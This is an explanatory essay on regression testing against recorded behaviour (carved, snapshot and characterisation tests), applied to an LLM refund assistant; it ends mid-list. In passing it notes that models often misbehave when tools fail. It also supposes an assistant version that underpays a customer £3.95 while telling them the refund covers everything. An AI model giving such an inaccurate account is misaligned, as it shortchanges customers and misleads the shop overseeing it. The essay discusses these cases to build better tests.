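# Testing a deployed AI system against its recorded past behaviour: carved, snapshot and characterisation tests

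## What it means to test a system against its recorded behaviour

A regression test checks that a change to software has not broken something that used to work. Programmers collect such tests in a suite and run it after every change. Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, say the purpose is to provide confidence that changes do not harm the software's existing behaviour. Software can also break without any change to its own code, because its environment has changed. The definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, which the testing company imbus gives in its glossary entry *regression testing*, therefore covers changes to both the program and its "operational environment".

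Every test needs a way to tell acceptable results from unacceptable ones, which testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. For a function that squares its input, the oracle is one line of arithmetic that accepts output *o* for input *i* if *o* = *i*². Few programs have an oracle that simple. Without a usable specification, a person has to judge each result, which is slow and expensive.

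Judging whether a system has behaved correctly can be hard. Bache and Rößler's *Approval Testing* (2018) gives the example of a programmer who wants to test that an airline's system can take a booking, and who must decide what result to expect. A booking adds rows to a database, changes the screen and leaves traces in log files. The programmer can list some of these effects by hand but will miss others, and the list of things that should not happen, such as a change to an unrelated table, is endless.

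With recording, nobody has to write down the right answers. The programmer runs the system, saves what it did, and requires later versions to do the same. The old version then serves as the oracle for the new one, an assumption that Barr and colleagues find implicit in regression testing generally. Recording matters most when nobody could write down the right answers. *Metamodel-Based Language-Agnostic Approach to Unit Test Generation From Execution Traces* (Darbord, 2025) describes work with the software company Berger-Levrault, which was moving decades-old Java applications to the web. The old code had very few unit tests, and its specifications were missing or out of date, but the applications ran, so their behaviour could be recorded.

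A second argument for recording concerns users. In *Characterization Testing*, the programmer Michael Feathers recalls fixing a bug early in his career and then hearing complaints from people who depended on the old behaviour and thought it was a feature. He concludes that a system in production in a way "becomes its own specification". This seems right for programs that have run for decades, since users and maintainers have had time to find any behaviour they could not accept. The argument is much weaker for a recording of a system that went live last month.

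### Four kinds of recorded test

This kind of testing has four common names, which people use loosely. Bache and Rößler count golden-master and characterisation tests as examples of approval testing, and describe snapshot testing as another term for "more or less the same thing". The names are still worth distinguishing, because the tests they refer to tend to use different recordings and to differ in who, if anyone, looked at the recording before it became the standard.

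A characterisation test records what a piece of existing code does, usually one small fact at a time, so that someone can then change the code safely. According to Santos's *Characterization Tests*, Feathers coined the term. In his recipe, which ploeh blog's *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) reprints, the programmer starts with an assertion that is sure to fail. Feathers demonstrates it on a short function that seems to strip HTML tags out of text. He asserts that the input "plain text" produces a null value. The test fails, and the failure message gives the real output, "plain text". He pastes that into the test, which now passes, and moves on to another input. The programmer sees each value before recording it but doesn't have to endorse it. Feathers often leaves a test in place when the behaviour looks strange, so long as nobody has established that it is a bug.

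Golden-master and approval tests usually cover more at once, saving a program's whole output for some input as the master copy. Approval testing adds an explicit decision by a person. The documentation of Approval Tests, an approval-testing tool, describes the saved file as "generated for you, but approved by you". When a later run produces different output, Bache and Rößler give the tester three choices. Rejecting the difference means fixing the code, approving it makes the new output the standard, and ignoring it stops the tool from flagging similar differences again. They argue that anyone moderately well informed about the system, programmer or not, can make most of these decisions.

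The first time a snapshot test runs, the tool saves the full output of a piece of code to a file without requiring anyone to look at it first. Developers may approve that output later, or never. On every later run, the tool compares the new output with the saved output character by character, as Vitest's *Snapshot Testing* explains for a popular JavaScript tool. Developers should read the saved file in code review and read the differences before they accept a new version, but they can accept all the differences unread with one keypress.

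To create a carved test, a tool records one component's inputs, state and result while the whole system does something realistic, then builds a small test that runs this component alone. *Observation-based unit test generation at Meta* (Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen, a tool that does this for functions in the Instagram app. TestGen saves the object a function belongs to, the parameters and the return value. The resulting test asserts that the function still returns the recorded value, so no person has to write the expected value. When the test fails, a developer has to decide whether the code or the test is out of date.

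Testing software against its recorded behaviour is not new. *jRapture* (Steven, Chandra and colleagues, 2000) presented a tool that captured and replayed runs of Java programs for testing. Feathers (2002) described "test coverings", sets of tests that hold the behaviour of old code fixed while a programmer works on it. Elbaum, Chin and colleagues named carving in *Carving Differential Unit Test Cases from System Test Cases* (2006) and published a fuller journal version in 2009. They called the resulting tests "differential" unit tests because their main purpose is to detect differences between versions of a component.

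### Sameness is not correctness

These tests can only detect differences. A pass means that the new version did what the old one did, and the old one may have been wrong. For example, tracing Feathers's tag-stripping function by hand on the input "a < b" gives only the letter "a" and a space. When the function reaches the less-than sign, it skips ahead to look for a slash or a closing bracket, finds neither, and drops the rest of the text. A characterisation test for this input would assert that the text disappears, so it would fail if somebody repaired the function.

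Barr and colleagues compare a practical oracle *D* with a hypothetical ground-truth oracle *G* that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if it accepts only behaviour that *G* accepts, written *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, and complete if it accepts everything that *G* accepts, written *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*. A strict recorded test accepts only the saved output, so it is unsound if that output was wrong and incomplete if another output would also have been right. Only unsoundness matters much when testing a function that computes sales tax, because there is one right figure. Incompleteness is the everyday problem when testing a program that writes sentences, since a reply can be worded well in many ways.

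A saved output can be correct when it is recorded and become wrong later. If a government changes a tax rate, every recorded invoice total is out of date, although no programmer has made a mistake. Barr and colleagues put changed requirements in a separate category because new verdicts have to replace the old ones for the affected inputs. The recording doesn't include the change in the law, so a person has to supply that information.

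### How a language model produces text

A large language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software samples from these probabilities, meaning that it draws one token at random with those odds. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, until the reply is finished. Because each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next, two runs that differ in one early word can differ in everything after it.

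A setting called temperature adjusts the odds. The model actually produces a raw score *z* for each candidate token, and the software divides every score by the temperature *T* before it converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose three words could follow "Your refund is", with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and the output looks steadier. At 2, they become roughly 47, 33 and 19 per cent. The order of the candidates never changes, as Neo4j notes in its teaching glossary. A higher temperature only makes the less likely words more likely, and the choice is already partly random at the ordinary setting of 1.

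Real Python warns that even a temperature of zero does not make the results fully deterministic, so a model may still produce different text from the same input. Some models no longer allow that setting. For example, Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

### A shop's refund assistant

A deployed AI system is more than its model. For example, a shop might use an assistant to handle refund requests. The assistant reads the customer's request and calls a tool that looks up the order in the shop's database. It then returns a decision and an amount as structured data for the shop's payment software to act on, and writes a message to the customer.

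The result also depends on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions which the customer doesn't see and which the software places before the customer's text. It depends too on the shop's returns policy, which a search step retrieves and adds to the prompt, on the look-up tool, and on the serving software, which runs the model and passes text in and out of it.

Any one of these can change while the rest stay the same. The shop may reword the system prompt, a lawyer may edit the returns policy, and a database engineer may rename a field in the order records. The model's supplier also makes changes. Anthropic tells customers in *Model deprecations* that it regularly retires older models and that applications may need updates to keep working. Its *Release notes* for November 2, 2026 announce a trial feature that keeps a long conversation on the company's servers, so that each later request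 carries only the new messages. A shop that adopts this feature changes how its prompts are assembled without editing their text. Under the ISO definition, all of these changes are reasons to run the regression tests.

One recorded case from the assistant might look like this:

| Item | Recorded value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model and temperature | The supplier's exact version name; 1.0 | Shop's settings |
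| System prompt | Version 14, saved in full | Shop |
| Retrieved policy | "Faulty goods, reported within 30 days of delivery: refund the price and the delivery charge." | Search step |
| Date of request | 14 March 2026 | Serving software |
| Request | "My kettle leaks from the base. Order 48213. I'd like my money back." | Customer |
| Tool call | `look_up_order("48213")` | Assistant |
| Tool result | Kettle, £34.00; delivery charge, £3.95; delivered 2 March 2026 | Order database |
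| Structured result | `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 37.95}` | Assistant |
| Message | "I'm sorry about the kettle. I've approved a refund of £37.95, which covers the kettle and the delivery charge." | Assistant |

Elbaum and colleagues use "pre-state" for the conditions a component starts from and "post-state" for the conditions it leaves behind. Here the post-state is the three rows that come from the assistant, and nearly everything else is pre-state. The order details are harder to classify because they arrive between the assistant's two calls to the model. The first call produces the tool call and the second produces the decision and the message, so the order details belong only to the second call's pre-state.

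In this case the assistant was right, because the kettle was faulty, the customer wrote 12 days after delivery, and £34.00 plus £3.95 is £37.95. If it had left out the delivery charge, the record would hold 34.00, and a test that required the same amount would pass every later version that underpaid the customer by £3.95. A snapshot test of the message has the opposite problem. If a new version opened with "Sorry to hear that your kettle is leaking" and refunded the same £37.95, the test would fail even though the customer would be no worse off.

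## How carved and snapshot tests work in ordinary software, and what they have caught

Anyone who builds a recorded test has to decide what to save and what to compare. Research on carving has exact names for these decisions. It deals with ordinary software, which usually does the same thing when given the same input. The shop's payment software is of this kind. When the refund assistant approves £37.95 for the leaking kettle, a method in that software, say `pay_refund(customer, amount)`, moves the money.

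A system test of that method would run the whole shop, from the customer's request to the bank transfer. This tests the method in a realistic situation, but it is slow, and a failure doesn't show much about which part is at fault. A unit test would call `pay_refund` directly, which is fast and precise, but somebody has to invent a believable customer to call it with. Elbaum and colleagues describe their differential unit tests as a hybrid of the two.

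### Capture, restore, run, compare

Their 2009 journal article sets out carving as a general scheme. During the system test, the tool saves the pre-state just before `pay_refund` starts, which here means the method's arguments and anything else in memory that the method could read. It saves the post-state when the method returns. If a programmer later rewrites the method, the tool loads the saved pre-state, runs the new version from there, and compares the result with the saved post-state.

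In symbols, let *m* be the old version of the method, *m*′ the new version and *s* the pre-state. The carved test is the pair (*s*, *m*(*s*)). Replay computes *m*′(*s*), and the test passes if

*c*(*m*(*s*)) = *c*(*m*′(*s*))

where *c* is the comparison function, which reduces each result to the parts that must agree. If *c* keeps everything, the two post-states have to be identical.

Nothing else in the shop has to run, so the test is quick, and a difference points at one method. The drawback is that the input stays frozen. Suppose a programmer breaks the code that works out the amount, and it starts sending 34.00 to `pay_refund`. The carved test of `pay_refund` still passes, because it still supplies 37.95. Only a system test, or a test carved from the code that works out the amount, could fail. (A neighbouring technique, which Saff and Ernst (2004), in *Automatic mock object creation for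 test factoring*, call test factoring, puts stand-ins in place of the components that the tested one calls.)

### How much state to keep

Saving the full state is rarely practical. The customer object refers to an account, the account to a ledger, and the ledger to every past transaction, so a tool that followed all these references could copy most of the program's memory. The 2009 article therefore allows for projections, which are functions that keep only part of a state. One kind keeps the objects that the tool can reach from the method's own object and arguments by following at most *k* references.

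The customer is an argument of `pay_refund`, so a recording with *k* = 1 includes the account, *k* = 2 adds the ledger and *k* = 3 adds the transactions. Suppose a new version of the method updates the account's balance correctly but enters the refund in the ledger as a sale. A test recorded at *k* = 1 or 2 passes, because the wrong entry is outside the recording. A small *k* can also break the replay. If the method reads the ledger before it pays, a pre-state restored from a *k* = 1 recording has no ledger to read, and the method will probably crash.

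Where storage is cheap, it seems better to record a lot and compare only a small part of it, because a programmer can loosen a comparison at any time but can't compare something the tool never saved.

### What counts as a difference

`pay_refund` stamps each transaction with the time and a random reference number. Both will differ on replay even if the code hasn't changed, so the tool has to normalise them (make them the same in both runs). It can set the clock and the random seed (the starting value from which a program derives its random numbers) to their recorded values. Or it can replace every date and reference number with a fixed placeholder before it compares the results. Placeholders are less work, but they hide faults in the values they replace, such as a refund wrongly dated 1970.

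After normalisation, the programmer still has to choose the comparison function. Here is how three choices would respond to a fault and to a harmless change in `pay_refund`:

| What must agree | The refund goes to another customer's account | A programmer adds an unused field to each transaction |
|---|---|---|
| The return value, "paid" | Passes | Passes |
| The return value and the customer's balance | Fails | Passes |
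| The whole post-state | Fails | Fails |

The comparisons become more sensitive further down the table. A comparison *c*₁ is at least as sensitive as another, *c*₂, if it detects every difference that *c*₂ detects, meaning that *c*₂(*a*) ≠ *c*₂(*b*) implies *c*₁(*a*) ≠ *c*₁(*b*) for any two results *a* and *b*. A more sensitive comparison catches every fault that a less sensitive one catches, but it also raises all the same false alarms and may add new ones. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, a test that checks only the balance and a test that checks only the return value can each catch faults that the other misses.

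Snapshot tests are usually sensitive to small changes. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a web project, in which a test drags a slider and is meant to check that it ends up at the left edge. The saved snapshot is about 250 lines long and includes layout rules and the colour of a border, so changing that colour breaks the test even if the slider still works. Jest, the JavaScript testing tool that the project uses, also lets a programmer record a single value inside the test itself. A second version of the test, which is also a snapshot test, records and compares only the slider's position, "0px".

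### When a recording will not replay

A carved test can fail before it has a result to compare, because the tool cannot rebuild the saved objects or the method cannot run from them. For example, if a programmer splits the customer's `name` into two fields, an old recording no longer fits the new class. This is a replay failure, and it is not evidence of a regression. A test suite that reports replay failures and changed results in the same way will waste its readers' time.

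One way to find out how often tests fail because of the recording is to replay them on the version of the software that produced them. The code hasn't changed, so any failure comes from the recording. Wachter, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) did this in *Serializing Java Objects in Plain Code* with ProDJ, a tool that generates tests from objects it observes in running Java programs. They used four open-source applications in ordinary ways, such as converting a PDF to images and ordering goods from an online shop. Only 1,038 of the 1,733 tests ProDJ generated (59.9 per cent) passed.

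Most of the failures had mundane causes. To keep the tests short, ProDJ saved at most 25 elements of any array, and 37 tests of the PDF program failed because they needed more. Another 11 tried to read a file that no longer existed, and 22 called methods that only code in the same package can use. The online shop had the lowest pass rate, with 403 of 904 tests passing. Its framework fills in parts of objects automatically while the program runs, and ProDJ's rebuilt copies lacked those parts. A mature tool would probably do better, since ProDJ is a research prototype. But the file and the parts the framework fills in come from outside the object, so a recorder that saves only the object will always miss them.

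Wachter and colleagues built ProDJ to make recordings readable. Carving tools usually save objects in a data format such as XML or JSON, and the resulting tests can be very long. ProDJ writes the recording as ordinary Java code instead. Some tests in their study ran to almost 1,800 lines in the data formats but fewer than 30 in ProDJ's code. ProDJ looks for the simplest sequence of normal calls that would create the object. If an object has private contents that no such call can set, ProDJ records the calls that changed the object during the run and writes those into the test.

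One generated test for a route-planning program gives a method the angles −1.97 and 2.74 (in radians, rounded) and expects −3.54. A reader who knows that a full turn is 6.28 radians can see that the method has subtracted a full turn from the second angle. When Wachter and colleagues asked 17 developers which test in each pair was more readable, they chose plain code in 79 of 85 votes. One developer cast five of the six opposing votes and gave a reasonable argument for saved data files. Programming tools automatically update Java code in tests when somebody renames or restructures a class, but they don't update JSON or XML, so a saved data file is more likely to expose an unintended change.

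### The Siena experiment

In their 2009 article, Elbaum and colleagues also measured whether carved tests could replace the slow tests they came from. They used Siena, a program that passes notifications of events between other programs, and carved about 20,000 unit tests from 503 system tests, or roughly 40 for each. They built several suites that kept different amounts of state and ran them on later versions of Siena.

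Replaying the carved tests took about 2 per cent of the time needed to run the full set of system tests. A team in a hurry wouldn't rerun everything, so a fairer comparison is with running only the system tests that a change could affect. The carved tests took, on average, a tenth of the time needed with the best technique Elbaum and colleagues tried for selecting those tests.

Most of the carved suites also found as many faults as the system tests did, but one of those recorded at depth 1 missed a fault. A projection can cause such a miss, and the test results don't show it, because a test that never saved the relevant object still passes.

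The carved tests also raised false alarms. In one case, 13 of 65 failed on a correct change. Carving is prone to this because it tests behaviour inside the program. A programmer can change what a method passes to other methods and adjust those methods to match, so that the whole program behaves as before. A carved test of the method would then fail, even though a system test that compares only the final output would pass. Somebody has to investigate all 13 failures, or at least enough to see that they share a cause.

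### Why the inputs should be real

A tool can also generate unit tests without carving, by calling methods in random order with random values until something breaks. This needs no recording and explores situations that no user has reached yet, but many of those situations could never occur in real use.

Gross, Fraser and Zeller (2012), in *Exploring Realistic Program Behavior*, ran a random test generator called Randoop for 15 minutes on each of five small to medium-sized Java programs, and it reported 181 failures. They examined every failure and found that no user of the programs could have caused any of them. In an address-book program, 112 failures had a single cause. Randoop had created two address books and then used a category from one inside the other, although the real application only ever has one address book. They had to cut the original failing test from 88 calls to a handful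 before the cause became clear. Diagnosis took three to four minutes per failure, so examining all 181 took between 9 and 12 hours and found no bugs.

Gross and colleagues also tested the programs with their own tool, which only clicks buttons and types into windows, as a user would, and found six errors. The pocket calculator, for example, displayed the result of 500 × 2 as "1,000" and then failed to parse the comma when asked to add 1, an error a real user could hit within seconds.

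Kampmann and Zeller (2018), in *Carving Parameterized Unit Tests*, tried to keep the benefits of made-up inputs without the false alarms. Their tool, Basilisk, starts from a recorded run of a C program. If someone types "1 + 2" into a command-line calculator, Basilisk records the call to the internal addition function and identifies which values in the call also appear in the typed input, here 1 and 2. It then calls the function many times from the same recorded state, replacing those values with other numbers. If a pair such as 10 and 20 causes a crash, Basilisk puts the pair back into the original input, giving "10 + 20", and runs the whole calculator on it, a step they call lifting. It reports the crash only if the calculator crashes too.

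Lifting would also help with `pay_refund`. A random test might find that a refund of −£3 crashes the method. If earlier code in the shop rejects negative amounts, the crash will never happen in practice, and running the whole shop with that amount would show this.

In experiments on seven programs, the carved tests ran about 30 times faster than tests of the whole program. This speed was useful because Basilisk ran nearly three million carved tests to find about 1,500 worth lifting. Some carved tests failed, but none of those failures recurred after lifting, so without that final check they would all have been false alarms. The experiment therefore gave evidence that the method filters out false crashes, but no evidence that it finds real ones.

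A recorded input avoids this problem because the program has already received it at least once. But the suite can only cover what happened while the program was being recorded. If no customer returned an item bought with a gift voucher during the week of recording, the carved tests won't cover that kind of return.

### TestGen at Meta

Of these studies, the one on TestGen is the largest trial of carving in industry. Alshahwan and colleagues had to make the tool record Instagram, an app with many millions of lines of code, without slowing the app so much that its behaviour changed.

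TestGen adds recording instructions to an intermediate form of the code while the app is being compiled, so the source files don't change. The instructions run at the start of each chosen method and at each point where it can return, and they save the recorded data in the background. Rebuilding all of Instagram with these instructions would take very long, so engineers choose the files they want tests for.

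Size was the main obstacle. Saving one Instagram object in full could take hours because it led to so many other objects. TestGen therefore uses a depth limit, like the *k* in Elbaum and colleagues' scheme. If a `Foo` contains an `A`, which contains a `B`, then saving the `Foo` at depth 1 keeps the `A` and puts an empty value in place of the `B`. TestGen also saves each distinct object only once per run, and writes a pointer to that copy wherever the object appears again. Before a test runs, it replaces the pointers with the saved objects. This can restore more levels than the limit allows, so TestGen trims the result again. It also marks any object that contains itself, to avoid an endless loop.

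TestGen's comparison function is deliberately lenient. It converts the new return value to JSON and compares it with the saved one, but only on the fields that both contain. In the full app, many other methods run before the one under test and may fill in fields that stay unset when the method runs alone, so a strict comparison would fail on those fields every time. The lenient rule would presumably also pass a new version that had lost a field altogether. For methods that return nothing, the test only checks that the method finishes without an error.

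TestGen runs each new test five times on unchanged code and discards any that fail even once. A test that fails half the time has about a 3 per cent chance of passing all five runs, but one that fails once in a hundred runs has about a 95 per cent chance. From the remaining tests, the tool picks a smaller set that still covers as much code as possible, and a human reviews each proposed batch.

When a test fails later, it blocks the engineer's change from entering the main code. The failure message shows which field differs and gives both values. If the engineer intended the difference, they can update the expected value, re-record the test or delete it with one click.

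Between July and December 2023, 518 TestGen tests ran 9,617,349 times. They failed 75,722 times, just under 0.8 per cent of runs, and blocked 5,702 code changes. Alshahwan and colleagues count these as 5,702 faults in their abstract, which is too strong. They explain later that engineers often submit an experimental version just to see which tests fail, and that other tests may have caught the same problems. The total also doesn't separate mistakes from intended changes that an engineer resolved by updating the test. The numbers do show that carved tests can run millions of times in a large company without overwhelming its engineers with failures, but 518 tests is a cautious start when the tool could have generated hundreds of thousands.

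They also checked how much of the app carving could cover. Meta had 5,284 end-to-end tests for Instagram, of which 4,361 were reliable. The end-to-end tests covered 14,621 of the app's Kotlin files, about 40 per cent of the total (Kotlin is one of the app's two main languages). Recording the reliable tests gave TestGen enough to produce tests for 12,827 of those files. Carving could not produce tests for files that the end-to-end tests didn't cover.

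### Thirteen crashes out of sixteen

In a separate study of serious past bugs, Alshahwan and colleagues randomly chose 16 regressions that had got into Instagram's main code in October and November 2023 and held up a release until engineers fixed them. They used TestGen to generate tests for the affected files, then undid each fix to see whether a test would fail. The tests caught 13 of the regressions. Two of the others were in unnamed objects that a unit test cannot call, and one was in a private method, which TestGen does not test by design.

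This is a better measure than the count of blocked changes, because the bugs were certainly real and important. But it measures what TestGen can catch when its tests cover the right files. The researchers knew which files those were, and a suite of 518 tests spread over Instagram would have covered few of them.

All 16 bugs were also crashes. Typically, a method used an object that didn't exist or treated an object of one type as another. A test can detect a crash without a recorded answer. It restores a realistic pre-state, runs the method and fails if the method throws an error. Barr and colleagues would call this an implicit oracle, since nearly any program should avoid crashing whatever its specification says. The 13 successes are therefore good evidence for recording realistic inputs, but almost no evidence about whether comparing outputs works.

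This matters for the refund assistant because it can fail without crashing. If the look-up tool fails or the model returns JSON that the payment software can't read, a carved test would probably catch the problem, much as TestGen caught its 13. But suppose a new version leaves out the delivery charge, approves £34.00, and tells the customer that this covers everything. The JSON is valid, no software raises an error, and the message reads as well as the old one did. To catch this, the test has to compare the new amount with the recorded one. The back-test doesn't show how well such comparisons work even for ordinary code, and they are harder for the assistant because its wording also changes for harmless reasons.

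### How much snapshot tests add

Snapshot tests do compare outputs, and Fujita and colleagues have measured what these tests contribute. They started with 13,256 popular JavaScript projects on GitHub and found 340 that used Jest's snapshot tests. They could run the tests for 249 of these, and ran each project's suite three times: in full, without the snapshot tests, and with only the snapshot tests.

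Fujita and colleagues first measured coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. The median project reached 86.7 per cent with all its tests, 69.9 per cent without snapshot tests and 59.6 per cent with snapshot tests alone. The median coverage that only snapshot tests provided was 4.4 per cent, because other tests also run most of the code that snapshot tests run. The difference of about 17 points between the first two medians does not measure the gain in a typical project.

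Coverage only shows that a test ran some code, and a test can run a faulty line and still pass. They therefore also used mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small deliberate error in the program, such as changing a plus sign to a minus or `<` to `<=`, and reruns the tests. The suite detects the error if any test fails or the tests get stuck in an endless loop. The mutation score is the share of these errors that the suite detects. Mutation testing worked in only 51 projects, partly because every test has to pass before the tool can begin.

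| Tests that ran | Median coverage, 249 projects | Median mutation score, 51 projects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 36.5% |
| All except snapshot tests | 69.9% | 28.8% |
| Snapshot tests only | 59.6% | 22.2% |

The snapshots seem useful here, because in the median project they alone detected 9.5 per cent of the planted errors, about as many as only the other tests detected (9.9 per cent). Snapshot tests and other tests run much of the same code but can detect different errors in it. One developer in the survey described below gave a plausible reason. A programmer who changes one input will test the output they expect to change, whereas a snapshot of everything also shows when some other output has changed.

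The benefit may not be equal for all kinds of error. For arithmetic errors, which a shop would worry about in a refund, the median detection rate was 1.5 per cent for snapshot tests and 31.6 per cent for the others. But the typical project had only five such errors, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Fujita and colleagues corrected for comparing 16 kinds of error.

These figures may overstate the value of snapshot tests. Mutation testing treats every change to the program as an error, so a suite scores well for detecting changes and is never penalised for false alarms. This favours snapshot tests, which fail whenever anything changes, but in real work many changes are improvements. Switching off the snapshot tests in an existing project also doesn't show what its programmers would have done without them. They might have written more tests of other kinds, or left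 the code untested.

Fujita and colleagues sent a survey to 1,159 developers who had worked on snapshot tests, and used the replies of 60. Of these, 53.3 per cent praised how easy the tests are to write. The most common complaint, from 28.3 per cent, was that results are hard to review or interpret, and 21.7 per cent complained of false positives, where a test fails although nothing is wrong. For example, renaming one style class can break every snapshot that contains it, even in tests meant to check something else.

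A further 16.7 per cent said it was easy to overlook a problem and update the snapshot by accident. This probably follows from the first two complaints. One developer wrote that snapshots too large to review end up "ignored or updated without thought". If a faulty output is saved this way, later test runs are compared against it.

These percentages are rough because about 5 per cent of the people invited took part. They answered an open question, so the figures show which problems came to mind, not how many people had met each one. A developer who didn't mention accidental updates may have made several without noticing.

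Six people (10 per cent) mentioned flakiness, the fewest for any problem listed here. They blamed dates, generated identifiers and other values that change from run to run. One said that results often depend on the current time or processor speed, so the team has to clean them up before comparing them with the snapshot. This person saw no way to improve on that.

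## Recording an AI system: what a faithful observation contains

A call to a language model seems easier to record than the Instagram methods that TestGen records, because the model normally keeps no state between calls. The request therefore contains nearly everything the model can use, and the recorder doesn't have to decide how deep to follow references through memory. But the customer's message is only a small part of the request, and some of what affects the answer isn't in the request at all.

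### Before the call

It is safest to save the complete request just before it leaves the shop's software. A recorder that saves the prompt template and the customer's details separately has to rebuild the prompt later, and the code that joins them may have changed by then.

Suppose the shop replays the case of the leaking kettle in June, three months after the customer wrote. Each item that the recorder failed to save can spoil the replay in its own way:

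| Missing from the recording | What can go wrong in June |
|---|---|
| Full text of the system prompt | Somebody has overwritten version 14, so the label "version 14" is useless |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | If the customer gave the order number two messages earlier, the assistant has nothing to look up |
| Full text of the retrieved policy | A lawyer has cut the 30 days to 10, and the assistant refuses a customer who wrote on day 12 |
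| Tool definitions | The model reads a description of `look_up_order` when it decides whether to call it, and a programmer has reworded the description |
| Tool results | The live database shows that order 48213 has already had its refund, so the assistant refuses a second one |
| Date of the request | The assistant takes today's date and finds the claim two months late |
| Temperature and other settings | The assistant gives its less likely answers more or less often than it did in March |
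| Exact model version | Nobody can tell whether the replay uses the same model |
| Serving configuration | A change by the supplier looks like a change by the shop |

Several of these would look like regressions, although the assistant would be responding correctly to what it was given.

A recording of the refund assistant needs only an order record from outside the conversation, but a recording of an assistant that edits code also needs the files. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding assistant. They restored the code as it stood at the time, including files not yet added to version control, and could use only sessions for which they had all of it. They also kept the original tool responses, partly because these preserve temporary failures such as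 a lost connection. Models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly, so a recorder that saves only successful tool calls misses some of the most useful cases.

Even a perfect copy of the request may differ from what the model received. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, which lists the fields of the company's current response object, describes an optional setting that drops the oldest items when a conversation is too long for the model. If the customer gave the order number in the first message, the recording would still contain it after the server had dropped it. A request can also refer to the previous response by an identifier instead of repeating the conversation, but the previous system instructions then do not carry over. A recorder that joins the turns together afterwards might restore instructions that the model never received. One field of the response lists any earlier reasoning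 that the server withheld from the model, which is a good reason to save the whole response object.

Settings that the shop leaves out need recording too. Reasoning effort, for instance, controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the default depends on the model, and for GPT-5.5 it is "medium". A blank in the recording therefore means different values for different models.

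### After the call

The recorder should save the assistant's text, its structured result and every tool call, in order and with its arguments. It should also save the reason the model stopped, because a message that breaks off in mid-sentence may have reached its token limit. An empty reply may have the same cause, since OpenAI warns that a model can use up the whole limit on reasoning before it writes any visible text.

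Some suppliers also offer token probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lets a developer request the probability of each token in the reply and of up to 20 alternatives at each position, though support for settings varies between models. If the assistant wrote "approve" with a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" had 0.1, a single recording would show how close the decision was. This works less well for a model that reasons first, because the reasoning has probably settled the decision by the time the model writes it. "Approve" may then have a probability near 1 even though another run would have ended in a refusal.

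Side effects are changes outside the reply, such as the payment itself. The sentence "I've approved a refund of £37.95" doesn't prove that any money moved, so the recorder should use the payment software's own log to record whether it did.

### What standard tools record

Many teams will already have some of this data because they trace their software, logging each step it takes to handle a request. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open tracing standard OpenTelemetry, specifies which details of a model call tools should log. The basic details include the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the number of tokens and the reason for stopping.

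OpenTelemetry treats prompts, replies, system instructions, tool arguments and tool results as optional, and tracing tools should leave them out unless a developer asks for them. There is good reason for this, because the content is often large and sensitive, and regulations may restrict who can store or see it. But a shop that switched on tracing and kept the defaults would record only that a model had answered at temperature 1.0 and stopped normally, with nothing about the kettle, the order or the refund.

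Even with everything switched on, the record has gaps. The conventions specify at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but neither would show that a lawyer had edited the returns policy. The field for a tool's result covers only successful calls. The list of fields for a model call doesn't include reasoning effort or token probabilities. These details may change, since OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says that the conventions now have their own repository, and TrueFoundry, a software vendor, says they are still in development there.

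Suppliers' own interfaces also leave out some data by default. OpenAI returns web search sources, file search results and the output of code the model ran only if the developer requests each one.

Changes to the supplier's servers are the hardest part of the pre-state to record. OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint" with each reply. According to OpenAI's guide to reproducible outputs, this code identified the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration, and the company might update the infrastructure's settings a few times a year. The current reference marks both the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated, and the newer response object contains neither. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* still recommends logging the fingerprint, but a team can no longer count on receiving one. Microsoft also warned that replies could vary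 even when the seed and the fingerprint both matched. The service tier, the class of speed and price at which the supplier handled the request, is still available. The recorder should save the tier reported in the response, because it can differ from the one requested.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning affects the result as much as any other text the model has written, but the shop cannot record it in readable form. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company never returns the raw reasoning. A developer can get a summary written by a different model, but has to ask for it on the newest models. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides summaries on request. A summary may help someone investigate an odd refund, but comparing summaries between versions would be unreliable, because a difference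 could come from the summariser.

Both companies can return the full reasoning in encrypted form for the developer to send back with later calls. The refund assistant needs this within a single request, because it calls the model twice and the second call should receive the reasoning from the first. The encrypted block is therefore part of the second call's pre-state, although nobody at the shop can read it.

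A replay can lose this reasoning without raising an error. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on four current Claude models a block of reasoning works only for the account that created it or a linked account. If an outside auditor sends the shop's recording from an unlinked account, the server drops the block and answers anyway, so the auditor would be testing an assistant that had lost part of its pre-state. Anthropic may also silently switch off reasoning for a request whose history is incompatible with it.

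### Three grades of fidelity

It helps to grade recordings by what a team can do with them:

- A transcript holds the conversation and the tool calls in a form that a person can read. The shop can use it to settle a complaint or judge whether a refund was right, but not to rerun the case.
- A replayable record adds the rest of the pre-state, so that the shop can run the same or another version of the assistant from the same starting point. It still holds only one result.
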